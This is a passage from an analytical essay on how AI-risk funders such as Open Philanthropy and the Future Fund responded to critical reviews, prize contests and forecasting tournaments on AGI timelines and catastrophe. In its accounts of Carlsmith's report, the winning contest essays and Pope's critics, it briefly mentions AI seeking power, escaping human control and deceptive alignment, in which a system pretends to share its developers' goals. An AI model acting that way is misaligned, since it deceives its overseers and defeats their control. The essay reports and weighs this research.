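which leaves a chance of about 20% that AGI would arrive by 2036. Davidson thought this was too high, because the rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their very first year. Starting from one in 300 instead, the chance in the year after 64 failures is 1/364, and the chance over 16 years is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. He also tried counting researchers' work or computing power instead of years, and combined the results using weights that he set by intuition. His final estimate was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

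The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected to the precision of an earlier figure, 7.3%, because the question was vague and the inputs were partly arbitrary. They wanted a wider range or an imprecise probability. The draft that Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers gave a range of 1% to 17% around a central estimate of roughly 7%. The published version dropped the decimal place, but its range was only one percentage point wider than the draft's.

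Robin Hanson had a more serious objection. He thought the method left out too many important details, and that such a simple model was better at estimating the date by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving than at estimating small chances of an early arrival, such as the 8% figure. The model gives every year from the start some chance of success, with the highest chance at the beginning. If AGI is very unlikely until researchers have solved certain problems, and then becomes likely quite suddenly, the model will be most wrong about the early years.

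Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive. He thought Davidson's number was as reasonable as any single number, but he wouldn't have bet on it. A single probability can't distinguish a coin known to be fair from one we know nothing about, since both get 50%. Halpern wanted several probabilities with a weight on each, and a decision rule that avoided the worst regrets.

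In his reply, Davidson worked through an example of how the choice of rule could affect a funder:

| What the funder does | Payoff if AGI comes soon | Payoff if AGI is a long way off |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in safety research | 3 | 0 |
| Keeps its money | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a funder gives five views equal weight, four of which imply that AGI is far away and one that it is near. On average, investing yields 3/5 and not investing yields 1, so a funder that maximises expected value won't invest. But if it invests and AGI is far away, its regret is 1 unit, while if it doesn't invest and AGI is near, its regret is 2. A funder that minimises its largest possible regret will therefore invest.

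Accepting Halpern's criticism might therefore have strengthened the case for spending on AI safety. Davidson still didn't adopt the alternative rule. He said he had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis, and that comparing rules would require a much more ambitious report.

### Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith wrote a report on how likely AI systems are to seek power in ways that cause an existential catastrophe. He broke the argument into premises and gave each a probability, which let critics show exactly where they disagreed. He collected the responses on a page titled *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which includes a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections.

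Open Philanthropy chose some of these reviewers because it expected them to disagree with Carlsmith, some by being more pessimistic and others by being more optimistic. Others were thoughtful people from different backgrounds, and a few came from an open invitation to a research institute. This is a good way to avoid hearing only from friends. The published record is incomplete, though, because an academic economist who works on AI wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

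One sceptical reviewer argued that the world already contains powerful agents with goals unlike one's own, such as China. The reviewer thought that competition and correction usually keep such agents in check and would probably do the same for AI. Someone who accepted this objection would give a lower probability than Carlsmith did to the step from misbehaving AI to permanent disaster, however precisely he had stated his figure.

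Carlsmith kept adding reviews until October 2023, including a set by superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Beckstead relied on Carlsmith's analysis for his own estimate. He wrote in 2022 that the reviews available by then were helpful to varying degrees, but that none would have changed his view enough to win one of the Future Fund's large prizes. He thought Carlsmith's overall figure was, if anything, somewhat low.

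### The dispute over whether the reviews mattered

In the comments on Beckstead's announcement, one reader asked why anybody should expect the Future Fund to change its mind when the earlier reviews had changed so little. Holden Karnofsky had written that his view of this as the most important century had survived all the scrutiny, and that he now believed it more strongly. But the commenter thought all three reviews of the report on AGI timelines were strongly negative, as were two of the three reviews on growth by academic economists. He argued that anyone who agreed with those reviews would not use the reports to make decisions the way Karnofsky and Beckstead did.

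The commenter found only two reviewers of the growth report who had little to disagree with, and one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked for the Future Fund. He wanted an example of a critical review changing the mind of someone at the fund, and an explanation of why these reviews hadn't. Without that, he warned, sceptical experts wouldn't bother to enter the contest, because every past attempt seemed to have failed. He had his own objections to the reports but didn't know where to begin, because he couldn't tell which would matter to someone who found the reports convincing.

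Davidson replied that the commenter had made the reviews sound worse than they were. The quoted criticisms of his timelines report were about excessive precision and the use of a single probability, not about his estimate being too high or people needing to worry less about AI. He accepted that Jones and Vollrath thought explosive growth much less likely than he did, but he had answered them in writing. He also thought the reviews had been useful even where nobody changed their mind, because he might have missed some large consideration entirely before them, and afterwards he knew that some experts disagreed and why.

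Davidson was right about Hájek and Strasser and largely right about Halpern. They objected to the estimate's precision and to how a funder should use it. If AI grants beat the alternatives at both 1% and 18%, a funder that maximises expected value can admit that 8% is far too precise and still spend its money the same way. But Davidson's reply doesn't address Hanson, who objected to using the method for early dates at all. Beckstead, who had prompted the report, did this in 2022 when he cited its 8% as support for his own estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043.

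The commenter reasonably asked whether the reports were fit to guide decisions, but the answer wouldn't necessarily have lowered anyone's estimate of AI risk. In the growth report, Davidson combined three sources to estimate a chance of about 44% that AI would be able to do any remote worker's job by 2080. He gave a weight of about 0.7 to Cotra's framework, which he took to imply 50%, and about 0.15 each to expert forecasts, at 45%, and his own timelines report, at 15%. If he had agreed that the timelines report was useless and dropped it, his estimate would have risen to about 49%. Beckstead depended less on the report, since he had found its general approach natural for years before Davidson wrote it up.

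The economists' reviews were more threatening, because they disputed the estimate. A reader who gave Vollrath's answer as much weight as Davidson's would halve the chance that explosive growth follows human-level AI, and the 10% would become 5%. A reader who fully accepted Vollrath's answer would put it close to zero. Davidson published a detailed case against the reviews, and both economists conceded parts of it. But neither came to agree with him, and he was judging the outcome of his own argument with them. Open Philanthropy could have asked somebody who had written neither the report nor a review to read the exchange and give a probability.

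Even full agreement with Vollrath might not have changed many grants. AI could escape human control without making the world economy grow by 30% a year, and he still gave a 20% chance of explosive growth in productivity, which would be an enormous change. A third commenter thought the critics' case was weak because Jones had appealed partly to intuition and Vollrath had left room for new products. The commenter thought somebody ought to be able to make a better case for lower probabilities than this, but believed the true probabilities were higher than the Future Fund's.

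Open Philanthropy later included both of Davidson's reports, along with a 2023 version of Carlsmith's, in a list of its main writings on AI risk. At least one senior colleague, Matt Clancy, was unpersuaded that AGI would cause explosive growth. Clancy, who ran its grants for innovation policy, explained his doubts on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Disagreeing was probably easier for him than for someone on the AI team, because his programme didn't depend on the answer.

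### Early and late reviews

The effect of a review may depend on how much its recipient has already invested, as research on escalation of commitment would suggest. The growth report offers a small test because its reviewers read it at different stages. Davidson says the report changed significantly after some reviews of earlier drafts. One early reader warned that capital might become more important and labour less, which would make existing laws of growth a poor guide. Davidson liked this framing and rewrote his argument in terms of any input that grows as output grows. Jones, Vollrath and Gaggl reviewed the final version. The most visible effect of Vollrath's review was the edit to the abstract.

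This fits the finding, discussed earlier, that people who have committed to a position spend their effort defending it. Another explanation is that a draft is easier to change than a finished report of nearly a hundred pages, and that authors at any stage accept help with an argument more readily than objections to its conclusion. The early reader suggested a better way to make the argument, while Jones and Vollrath thought its conclusion was wrong.

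Davidson's own work shows a larger revision at an early stage. His colleague David Roodman had fitted a simple curve to 12,000 years of economic history. Extended into the future, the curve implied explosive growth within a couple of decades and infinite output by 2047. Davidson assessed this model, compared it with the steady growth of the past 120 years, and gave AI-driven explosive growth this century a probability of "at least 10%". He also gave at least a 25% chance that growth would slow until the world economy took about 50 years to double. He was evidently willing to depart from a colleague's extrapolation, though few people would have taken a forecast of infinite output literally.

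Even Roodman's curve came long after Open Philanthropy made its main commitment. It had begun making AI grants in 2015, so all of these reviews reached an organisation that already considered AI a serious risk. The reviews also covered three reports by two authors at one funder, and most concerned the speed of AI progress or its economic effects rather than the probability of catastrophe. If Jones and Vollrath had received the early drafts, Davidson might have published a lower figure, or he might have written the same replies a few months sooner.

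## What happened when funders offered prizes for changing their minds?

In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that changed its mind about AI. Its funder, FTX, went bankrupt about seven weeks later, before anyone had won. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and paid six winners. All six were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges, but the organiser said the judges' views had not moved much.

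### What the Future Fund would pay for

Beckstead published his own credences and the changes that would earn a prize:

| Claim | Beckstead's credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
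| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Beckstead described these credences as betting odds he considered fair, and said they didn't necessarily represent the views of his colleagues or the fund's donors. He had said in advance what would be enough, whereas a funder that only invites criticism can always say later that none of it was strong enough. However, he was still the judge of whether his own credence had moved.

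By Bayes' rule, moving Beckstead from 15% to 7% required evidence about 2.3 times as likely if AGI would turn out safe as if it would end in catastrophe. Moving him to 35% required evidence that favoured catastrophe by about 3 to 1. For the $1.5 million prizes, the evidence had to favour safety by nearly 6 to 1 to get him below 3%, but catastrophe by 17 to 1 to get him above 75%. By this measure, the fund demanded less from people who thought it was too worried than from people who thought it wasn't worried enough.

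Some commenters wanted the fund to pay for smaller changes in proportion to their size. Under the published rules, two good entries that argued for opposite changes would cancel out and neither would win. The rules also gave an author with evidence on both sides a reason to publish only one side. Beckstead had explained in his announcement that large changes would have clearer consequences for the fund's work and would be easier to recognise.

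Another commenter supported him with an argument about the value of information. Suppose a funder is undecided between short and long timelines and splits its budget equally between projects suited to each. If its credence in short timelines rises to 51%, it should move 1% of its budget, and that money will do about 1% more good. If its credence rises to 60%, it should move 10%, and that money will do about 10% more good. A change ten times as large is therefore worth about a hundred times as much. The calculation assumes that returns diminish in a particular way, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that small errors in a risk estimate waste little money.

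Entrants could win money without changing Beckstead's mind. He offered $200,000 for a new standard analysis of any of the questions, even if it agreed with him, and $200,000 for the best critique of his position. If nobody won a larger prize, the fund also promised at least $195,000 in total to the six or more entries that informed it most.

### The jury and the rules of entry

Beckstead expected entrants to doubt that the fund would admit an expensive mistake, so he arranged for Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to choose a panel of superforecasters to review some of the most popular or most recommended entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused someone a large prize, the fund would pay that person at least $200,000, for up to one entry per question. Such an award could embarrass the fund, but the panel had no power to change its credences or grants. Beckstead called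 the panel "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people", and admitted that superforecasters had shown their skill only on short-term questions.

The jury could also miss good work by unknown authors, because it would look mainly at entries that had already attracted attention. The fund didn't promise to read everything either. It would rely partly on trusted researchers to point out entries that deserved attention, and it wouldn't explain why it had ignored an entry. One commenter pointed to a recent Open Philanthropy contest in which half the winners had received almost no votes or discussion online. Open Philanthropy had found them because it read every entry.

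At first the fund seems to have accepted only work posted on three online forums popular with effective altruists and AI safety researchers. After complaints, it also accepted entries published elsewhere, but planned to repost them on one of the forums. A commenter who liked the original rule said expert readers there would catch obvious mistakes. Another replied that these experts already agreed with the fund or were more pessimistic, so their votes would favour entries that shared their views.

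Entrants also complained that they didn't know Beckstead's cruxes, the beliefs that would change his answer to the main question if they changed. Several people who thought the risk was well above 15% assumed that Beckstead had read the same arguments they had, and they couldn't tell why his figure was lower. Beckstead said he would probably update if someone convinced him that the probabilities in Carlsmith's report should be much higher or lower. That helped anyone willing to argue in Carlsmith's terms, but not critics who rejected the whole approach.

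The most serious complaint was that the prizes covered too little. Beckstead had written that the fund might be right about AI but focusing on the wrong parts of the problem, yet nobody could win a large prize by showing this. He had also named both loss of control and concentration of power as dangers, but the question about catastrophe covered only loss of control. One commenter thought it would be very hard to lower Beckstead's 15% to 1.5%, and much easier to convince him that making AI safe would cost ten times as much as he had assumed. Either change would make AI grants about a tenth as cost-effective. Beckstead replied that he had wanted to start with something the fund could explain and judge fairly easily.

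Another commenter worried that entrants would attack arguments the fund didn't rely on, and that the fund would then treat its unclaimed $1.5 million as strong evidence that it was right. An unclaimed prize could equally have meant that three months was too short or that the best critics hadn't entered. FTX's bankruptcy ended the contest before anyone could learn whether an entry would win or how Beckstead would respond to a strong argument against his view. He wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

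### Open Philanthropy's replacement

Later that November, Jason Schukraft of Open Philanthropy announced that it would run its own contest so that people's work for the Future Fund wouldn't go to waste (Schukraft, 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). In the comments, one entrant to the Future Fund's contest said he almost certainly wouldn't have written his essay without a prize, and that it had taken no time from his other AI safety work. He had also noticed that prizes tempt people to keep ideas secret so that their entries will look more original.

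Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043, or on the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. They offered six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 and set no thresholds. The judges would give two-thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs, and one-third to how well it clarified the concepts. Manifund's *AI Worldviews* page let entrants sell investors a share of their possible winnings before the verdict.

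Open Philanthropy avoided two weaknesses of the earlier contest. Its screening panel graded every entry without knowing who wrote it and passed all the good-faith ones to the judges, who chose at least 24 finalists. Entrants submitted their essays through a form and didn't have to post them publicly, though Open Philanthropy encouraged them to.

Open Philanthropy told entrants less about cruxes than Beckstead had. It kept the judges' names secret and gave only the range of their credences, about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. An essay that argued for a 5% chance of catastrophe would have confirmed one judge's view and contradicted another's. Entrants would have learned a good deal from an explanation of why two colleagues with access to the same research disagreed by a factor of ten.

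The secrecy was meant to stop entrants from writing for one judge's beliefs. Prendergast's model of yes-men supports this approach, since an employee who doesn't know the boss's estimate can't copy it. But Open Philanthropy told entrants that its published reports on AI broadly represented the panel's views, so entrants could guess roughly what the judges thought.

All the judges worked for Open Philanthropy, although some came from its global health side. The philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader panel, saying that a foundation offering a prize to advance scientific knowledge would normally appoint one or two of its own people and fill the other places with leading outsiders. Schukraft shared his concern about groupthink. He expected most entrants to have the same basic worldview as the staff, and worried that the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style.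 But he wanted the entries to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, which he thought an outside judge would find harder to represent.

A commenter called Larks defended this decision with the example of a social conservative on the panel. An entrant might win with arguments that appealed to her but convinced nobody at Open Philanthropy, which would then learn nothing. Thorstad replied that a contest could aim for arguments that were actually compelling, rather than ones that Open Philanthropy found compelling.

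Only the staff could report whether an essay had changed their beliefs, but they weren't well placed to judge whether it should have changed them. The Future Fund addressed both problems by letting its staff award the prizes and an outside jury award additional ones. Open Philanthropy could have done the same at little extra cost.

### The winning essays

The contest drew 135 entries, according to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The six winners shared $225,000:

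- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow ($50,000) argued from interest rates that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to be very rich or dead have less reason to save, so rates should rise if they see either coming.
- Quintin Pope ($50,000) argued that human abilities leapt ahead because of details specific to human evolution, which gives no reason to expect a similar leap in AI.
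- David Wheaton ($37,500) put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1% by default.
- Zach Freitas-Groff ($37,500) based starting estimates of an AI takeover or catastrophe on classes of comparable events.
- Michael Cohen ($25,000) argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably not an existential danger.
- Alex Bates ($25,000) argued that taking uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe into account makes a low risk more likely than the usual estimates suggest.

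Several readers were surprised that the essay on interest rates had won. One thought it was already obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI. Another, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that people who expected AI to bring longer lives or enormous profits might invest more, which would push interest rates down. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, defended the essay. He said that investors lose money when they are wrong, so their doubts are at least some evidence against AGI arriving soon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal months earlier, but it hadn't occurred to him to enter it.

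Critics objected to Bates combining people's estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds. This method gives low estimates more influence than an ordinary average does. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 20%, the ordinary average is 10.5%, but Bates's method gives about 5%. A funder that thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use 10.5% to calculate the expected value of a grant. One critic said Bates's headline figure should have been the ordinary average of his results, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla replied that the geometric mean had predicted complex events better in practice. He thought Bates's main mistake was treating people's answers about each step as independent, when someone who doubts one step will often doubt the others.

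Pope's critics said he had misread the argument he was attacking. That argument concerned AI at or above human level, where even a small improvement might let a system deceive its developers. Pope answered that his essay had considered two ways AI abilities might suddenly jump, and had argued that people could manage both.

No prize went to anyone who argued that Open Philanthropy was too relaxed about AI risk. Marius Hobbhahn's essay on why AGI might arrive sooner than one of Open Philanthropy's main reports implied won nothing, though one reader singled it out for praise. A contest for unwelcome estimates could have rewarded arguments for more concern as well as arguments for less, because a funder that expects AGI later than it will arrive may need to change its plans as much as one that exaggerates the danger.

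### The forecasting tournament

Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. He called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

The institute had brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks to humanity. The forecasters worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for persuading others.

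 The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give these median estimates for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
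| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The last two rows come from a survey after the tournament, which only some of the forecasters answered.

If Beckstead had adopted the superforecasters' 1% as his own estimate, it would have been low enough to trigger the $1.5 million prize. The experts' 6% was below the 7% threshold for $500,000. But his estimate also included futures in which people survive with little control over what happens to them. Some forecasters gave low figures because they thought an AI would find it very hard to kill everyone and would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. That is a good argument against extinction, but it doesn't show that people would stay in control.

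The experts and superforecasters argued for months without agreeing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, despite the payments for persuasion. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' higher estimates may partly reflect the views of the community that Open Philanthropy belonged to. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risks.

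The way the institute asked the question may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's forecasters, who had more practice with probabilities or had thought about the subject before.

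A funder could accept the superforecasters' estimates without cutting its AI programme. When the institute asked both groups how to divide an extra $10,000 among ways to reduce existential risk, both gave AI the largest share. But bed nets weren't an option. In the invented comparison at the start, AI grants did less good than bed nets once the risk fell below 5%, so a funder comparing all causes might have decided differently.

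Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. The institute was therefore depending on Open Philanthropy for later work when it published the unwelcome estimates, and it received a prize for them. This is some evidence that grantees don't lose funding for publishing low estimates, though the institute was reporting other people's forecasts rather than its own.

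### What the judges learned

When Chris Leong asked how far the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft answered that its staff had no single view. Even for the judges, he wrote, "I wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". The judges had looked for the best challenges to their worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges were.

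Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimate or identified a crux, and said that a negative answer would be useful too. Mowshowitz complained that nobody could tell which arguments the judges had accepted and which they had merely found clear, so he expected most of the authors' and judges' effort to be wasted. Schukraft didn't answer these questions in the discussion. Open Philanthropy had published the range of the judges' credences before the contest, so he could easily have answered them in part by giving the new range afterwards.

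Schukraft said the judges sometimes liked an essay because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected, which made the argument easier for others to engage with. A contest that invites challenges should reward such essays. If a funder paid only for arguments it accepted, its strongest opponents would have little reason to enter, and the prizes would go to people who told it what it already almost believed. But a judge can admire an essay without changing their credence, so the awards are better evidence that Open Philanthropy valued criticism than that it acted on it.

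The prizes were also small, totaling $300,000, or about 0.2% of what the funder committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records the payment to the six authors, but neither it nor Schukraft's announcement mentions any grant that changed because of the essays. Spending on AI safety then grew quickly, so any reduction the essays caused would be hard to see.

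### How the arguments have fared

The tournament's superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* They have therefore lost some credibility as judges of AI progress, and the part of their case for a low risk of extinction that relied on slow progress is weaker. Their low estimates could still be right, and accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with people's estimates of long-term risk.

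The essay on interest rates described markets in early 2023. Investors have since put far more money into AI companies, which is why the pledges by Anthropic's founders are worth tens of billions of dollars. This investment makes it harder to claim that markets are ignoring AI, although investors can expect large profits from AI without expecting AGI.

Cohen's argument covers less of current practice than its title might suggest, because AI companies now also train their leading systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results instead of for copying people. Fast progress on tests of ability does little to settle the claims Pope and Wheaton made about how more advanced systems would develop and behave.

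## Have AI risk funders revised their estimates, and why?

The judges of the 2023 contest reported little change in their views, but two people who have led Coefficient Giving have publicly described changing their minds about AI, both in ways that favoured spending more on it. In 2012 the organisation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a long criticism of the best-known charity working on AI risk, and by 2016 he had made that risk a priority. Alexander Berger wrote in March 2026 that AI had progressed faster than he expected.

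### Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell. Some of his new acquaintances supported the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It argued that a very powerful AI would probably pursue goals that conflict with human ones unless its makers took great care. In a blog post (GiveWell 2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He didn't think the institute was a good use of a donor's money, but said he was "open to changing my mind in either direction".

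Two years later, Karnofsky set out his objections at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute hoped to work out a goal that a vastly intelligent AI could safely pursue without limit. Karnofsky imagined that the institute believed it had succeeded, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the AI on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

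Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps is a tool because it calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An "agent" calculates the best action and then carries it out. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that advanced AI could too. In that case, encouraging people to build agents would make a catastrophe more likely.

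He wasn't arguing that AI was safe. In the same post he called reducing existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" and said he would probably try to raise money for the institute if new arguments persuaded him. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Muehlhauser later worked on forecasting at Open Philanthropy.

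### Why he changed his mind

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalls that the lack of expert support had influenced him at least as much as any argument about tools. He had assumed that every important subject has experts. Since hardly anyone with relevant credentials endorsed the institute, he inferred that the real experts knew a strong counterargument and weren't bothering to make it.

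He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in the institute's concerns or feared looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss those concerns. He and his own colleagues started a short investigation in January 2014. By June he guessed that researchers were neglecting the problem rather than ignoring it for good reasons.

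His views changed most after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more clearly. He would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky didn't find the critics convincing, and none that he saw used his argument about tools. After a conference in early 2015, he concluded that the hidden counterargument didn't exist.

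Suppose, with invented numbers, that he was at first 70% sure that experts had a strong counterargument. If they had one, there was an 80% chance that they would publish it in response to the book. If they didn't, there was a 10% chance that he would mistake a weak criticism for a strong one. When he saw no convincing criticism, he should have lowered his credence that they had a strong counterargument from 70% to 34%.

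The inference depends on Karnofsky's ability to recognise a good criticism. If he would have missed half of the good criticisms, his credence should have fallen only to about 61%. He judged the critics himself, just as Davidson later judged his own exchange with the economists.

The experts' silence also gave him little evidence about the danger itself and could only remove a reason for dismissing the subject. He learned more from developments in AI. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, might produce an effective agent more easily than an effective tool. Deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers. In 2012 he had recognised both possibilities but thought them unlikely, so these developments directly weakened his main objection.

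By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the risk was real, but he wasn't sure it needed his money, since the book might have convinced other donors too. Over the following year Open Philanthropy helped fund a round of AI safety research grants and paid Daniel Dewey to survey the field, and Karnofsky changed his mind about how soon AI might transform the world. In 2016 he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority and a larger "bet" that year than any other focus area, though not necessarily in dollars. That September he summarised his change of mind for the public in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*.

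### How much credit he deserves

In 2012 Karnofsky had reasons to remain sceptical. He had built GiveWell on measurement and on doubts about ambitious charities, and he had criticised the institute publicly and at length. But he noticed that his expectations about the book had been wrong, and wrote down what he had learned from the mistake. Someone who mainly wanted to defend his record would have kept criticising the institute.

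But Karnofsky gave up less than someone closing an AI programme would have. He had never claimed the danger was small. GiveWell had no AI grants to cancel, and nobody there stood to lose a job if he became more worried. Agreeing with the institute had also become less embarrassing. In 2012 it meant siding with people many of his contacts considered "wacky", but by 2015 public figures and at least one mainstream AI researcher had expressed similar concerns. The book's reception was good evidence about whether experts had a rebuttal, but it also made the belief more respectable. Outsiders can't separate the two influences, and Karnofsky may not have been able to either.

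Karnofsky did consider whether his earlier scepticism had come from bad motives, such as stubbornness or not wanting to associate with low-status people. It didn't feel that way to him, but he knew no good way to check. Kunda's research gives some reason to discount that feeling, since people who reason towards a preferred answer also feel objective. Karnofsky added that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones, and that a reader with his former outlook could reasonably remain unconvinced.

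The lessons he drew may have made a later correction harder. He decided to treat a lack of expert endorsement as weaker evidence against an idea, to give more weight to arguments that interested effective altruists, and to require less proof that people had overlooked an unpopular idea rather than refuted it. These were sensible conclusions from his experience with AI. But a funder that follows them will learn less from the indifference of outside experts and depend more on people who already share its concerns. If Open Philanthropy had overestimated AI risk, its founder had become less likely to see that indifference as a warning sign.

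### Berger's slower conversion

Berger changed his mind mainly about the speed of AI progress. In his letter for Coefficient Giving, he recalls starting each of the last few years thinking that progress wouldn't necessarily slow down, but half expecting that it would. By March 2026, he saw continued fast progress as the normal course of events. He cited AI systems that did large parts of an engineering project by themselves, as well as measurements of AI's abilities from two organisations. Epoch's index showed no slowdown, and METR's estimate of the length of tasks that AI can complete seemed to be rising faster than before.

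A forecaster who makes good use of the evidence should be surprised in both directions about equally often. If he can already tell that next year's evidence will raise his estimate, he should raise it now. Three surprises in a row in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so Berger's experience is only weak evidence that he had been too slow to update. Someone who ran an AI funder and was looking for confirmation would more likely have updated too quickly. Berger was also cautious about his new view, noting that expecting a trend to continue because it has continued so far can create financial bubbles.

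Berger's organisation has begun to act on the possibility that AGI will arrive soon. Claire Zabel is building a team to prepare for it, and other teams are looking for ways to work faster. Technical AI safety giving had already more than tripled in 2025, but this is little evidence that anyone's risk estimate rose. Berger attributed the increase to better research opportunities and described it as a recovery from a slow start. In March 2026 he thought AI giving might not grow dramatically that year, because building new organisations takes time, but by August it was on course to pass $1 billion.

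### What a revision can show

A rising estimate, like a growing AI budget, is weak evidence that a funder wants the truth, because one that wanted confirmation would have raised it too. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that the observer starts with a credence of 50% that the funder wants the truth:

| What the funder does | Chance if it wants the truth | Chance if it wants confirmation | Observer's new credence that it wants the truth |
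|---|---|---|---|
| Raises its estimate after alarming evidence | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Lowers its estimate after reassuring evidence | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| Keeps its estimate after reassuring evidence | 30% | 90% | 25% |

Neither Karnofsky nor Berger reports ever lowering an estimate of AI risk. Good Ventures withdrew from some kinds of AI work in 2024 because its priorities changed, without making a new estimate. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder of work on AI risk, is closing, but its managers don't attribute this to a lower estimate either. At least a quarter of its remaining money will pay for the first grants of a new AI fund.

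The lack of a published downward revision counts heavily against a funder only if the funder received strong reassuring evidence. Suppose the observer thinks there was a 20% chance of such evidence appearing. With the probabilities in the table, a truth-seeking funder would have made no downward revision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a confirmation-seeking one. The observer's credence that the funder is truth-seeking should fall only from 50% to 47%.

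Open Philanthropy received some reassuring evidence, including the superforecasters' low estimates and the reviews by Jones and Vollrath. Berger also mentions that progress may have slowed in mid-2025. A slowdown of a few months should have made a careful forecaster expect AGI slightly later. Berger jokes that timelines sometimes seem to get longer in summer and shorter in winter, so estimates may well fall from time to time without anyone publishing the change. If a funder published its estimates on the same date every year, outsiders could see the falls as well as the rises.

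### How accurate were the forecasts of AI progress?

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on standard tests but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, but that could have been chance. Overall, the forecasts weren't biased towards faster or slower progress.

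Prieto doubted that every question was a good measure of AI progress. The questions about computing power mostly concerned supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, and the answers to those about the number of papers in a six-month period might depend on conference deadlines. Without these questions, the results would look more like evidence that AI was moving faster than expected. A funder should be wary of discarding questions with disappointing results after seeing the answers, even for good reasons like these. Prieto included them in his published results and warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked his analysis.

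The forecasts weren't very informative either. Prieto scored them on a scale where 0 is no better than treating every possible answer as equally likely. The commissioned forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the whole site, even though forecasters could win prizes. A mixed group of leading forecasters and AI safety experts had answered an earlier set of questions and scored 1.77 on the comparable ones. The group showed no overall tendency to expect faster AI progress than occurred, though only 34 questions in that set had resolved.

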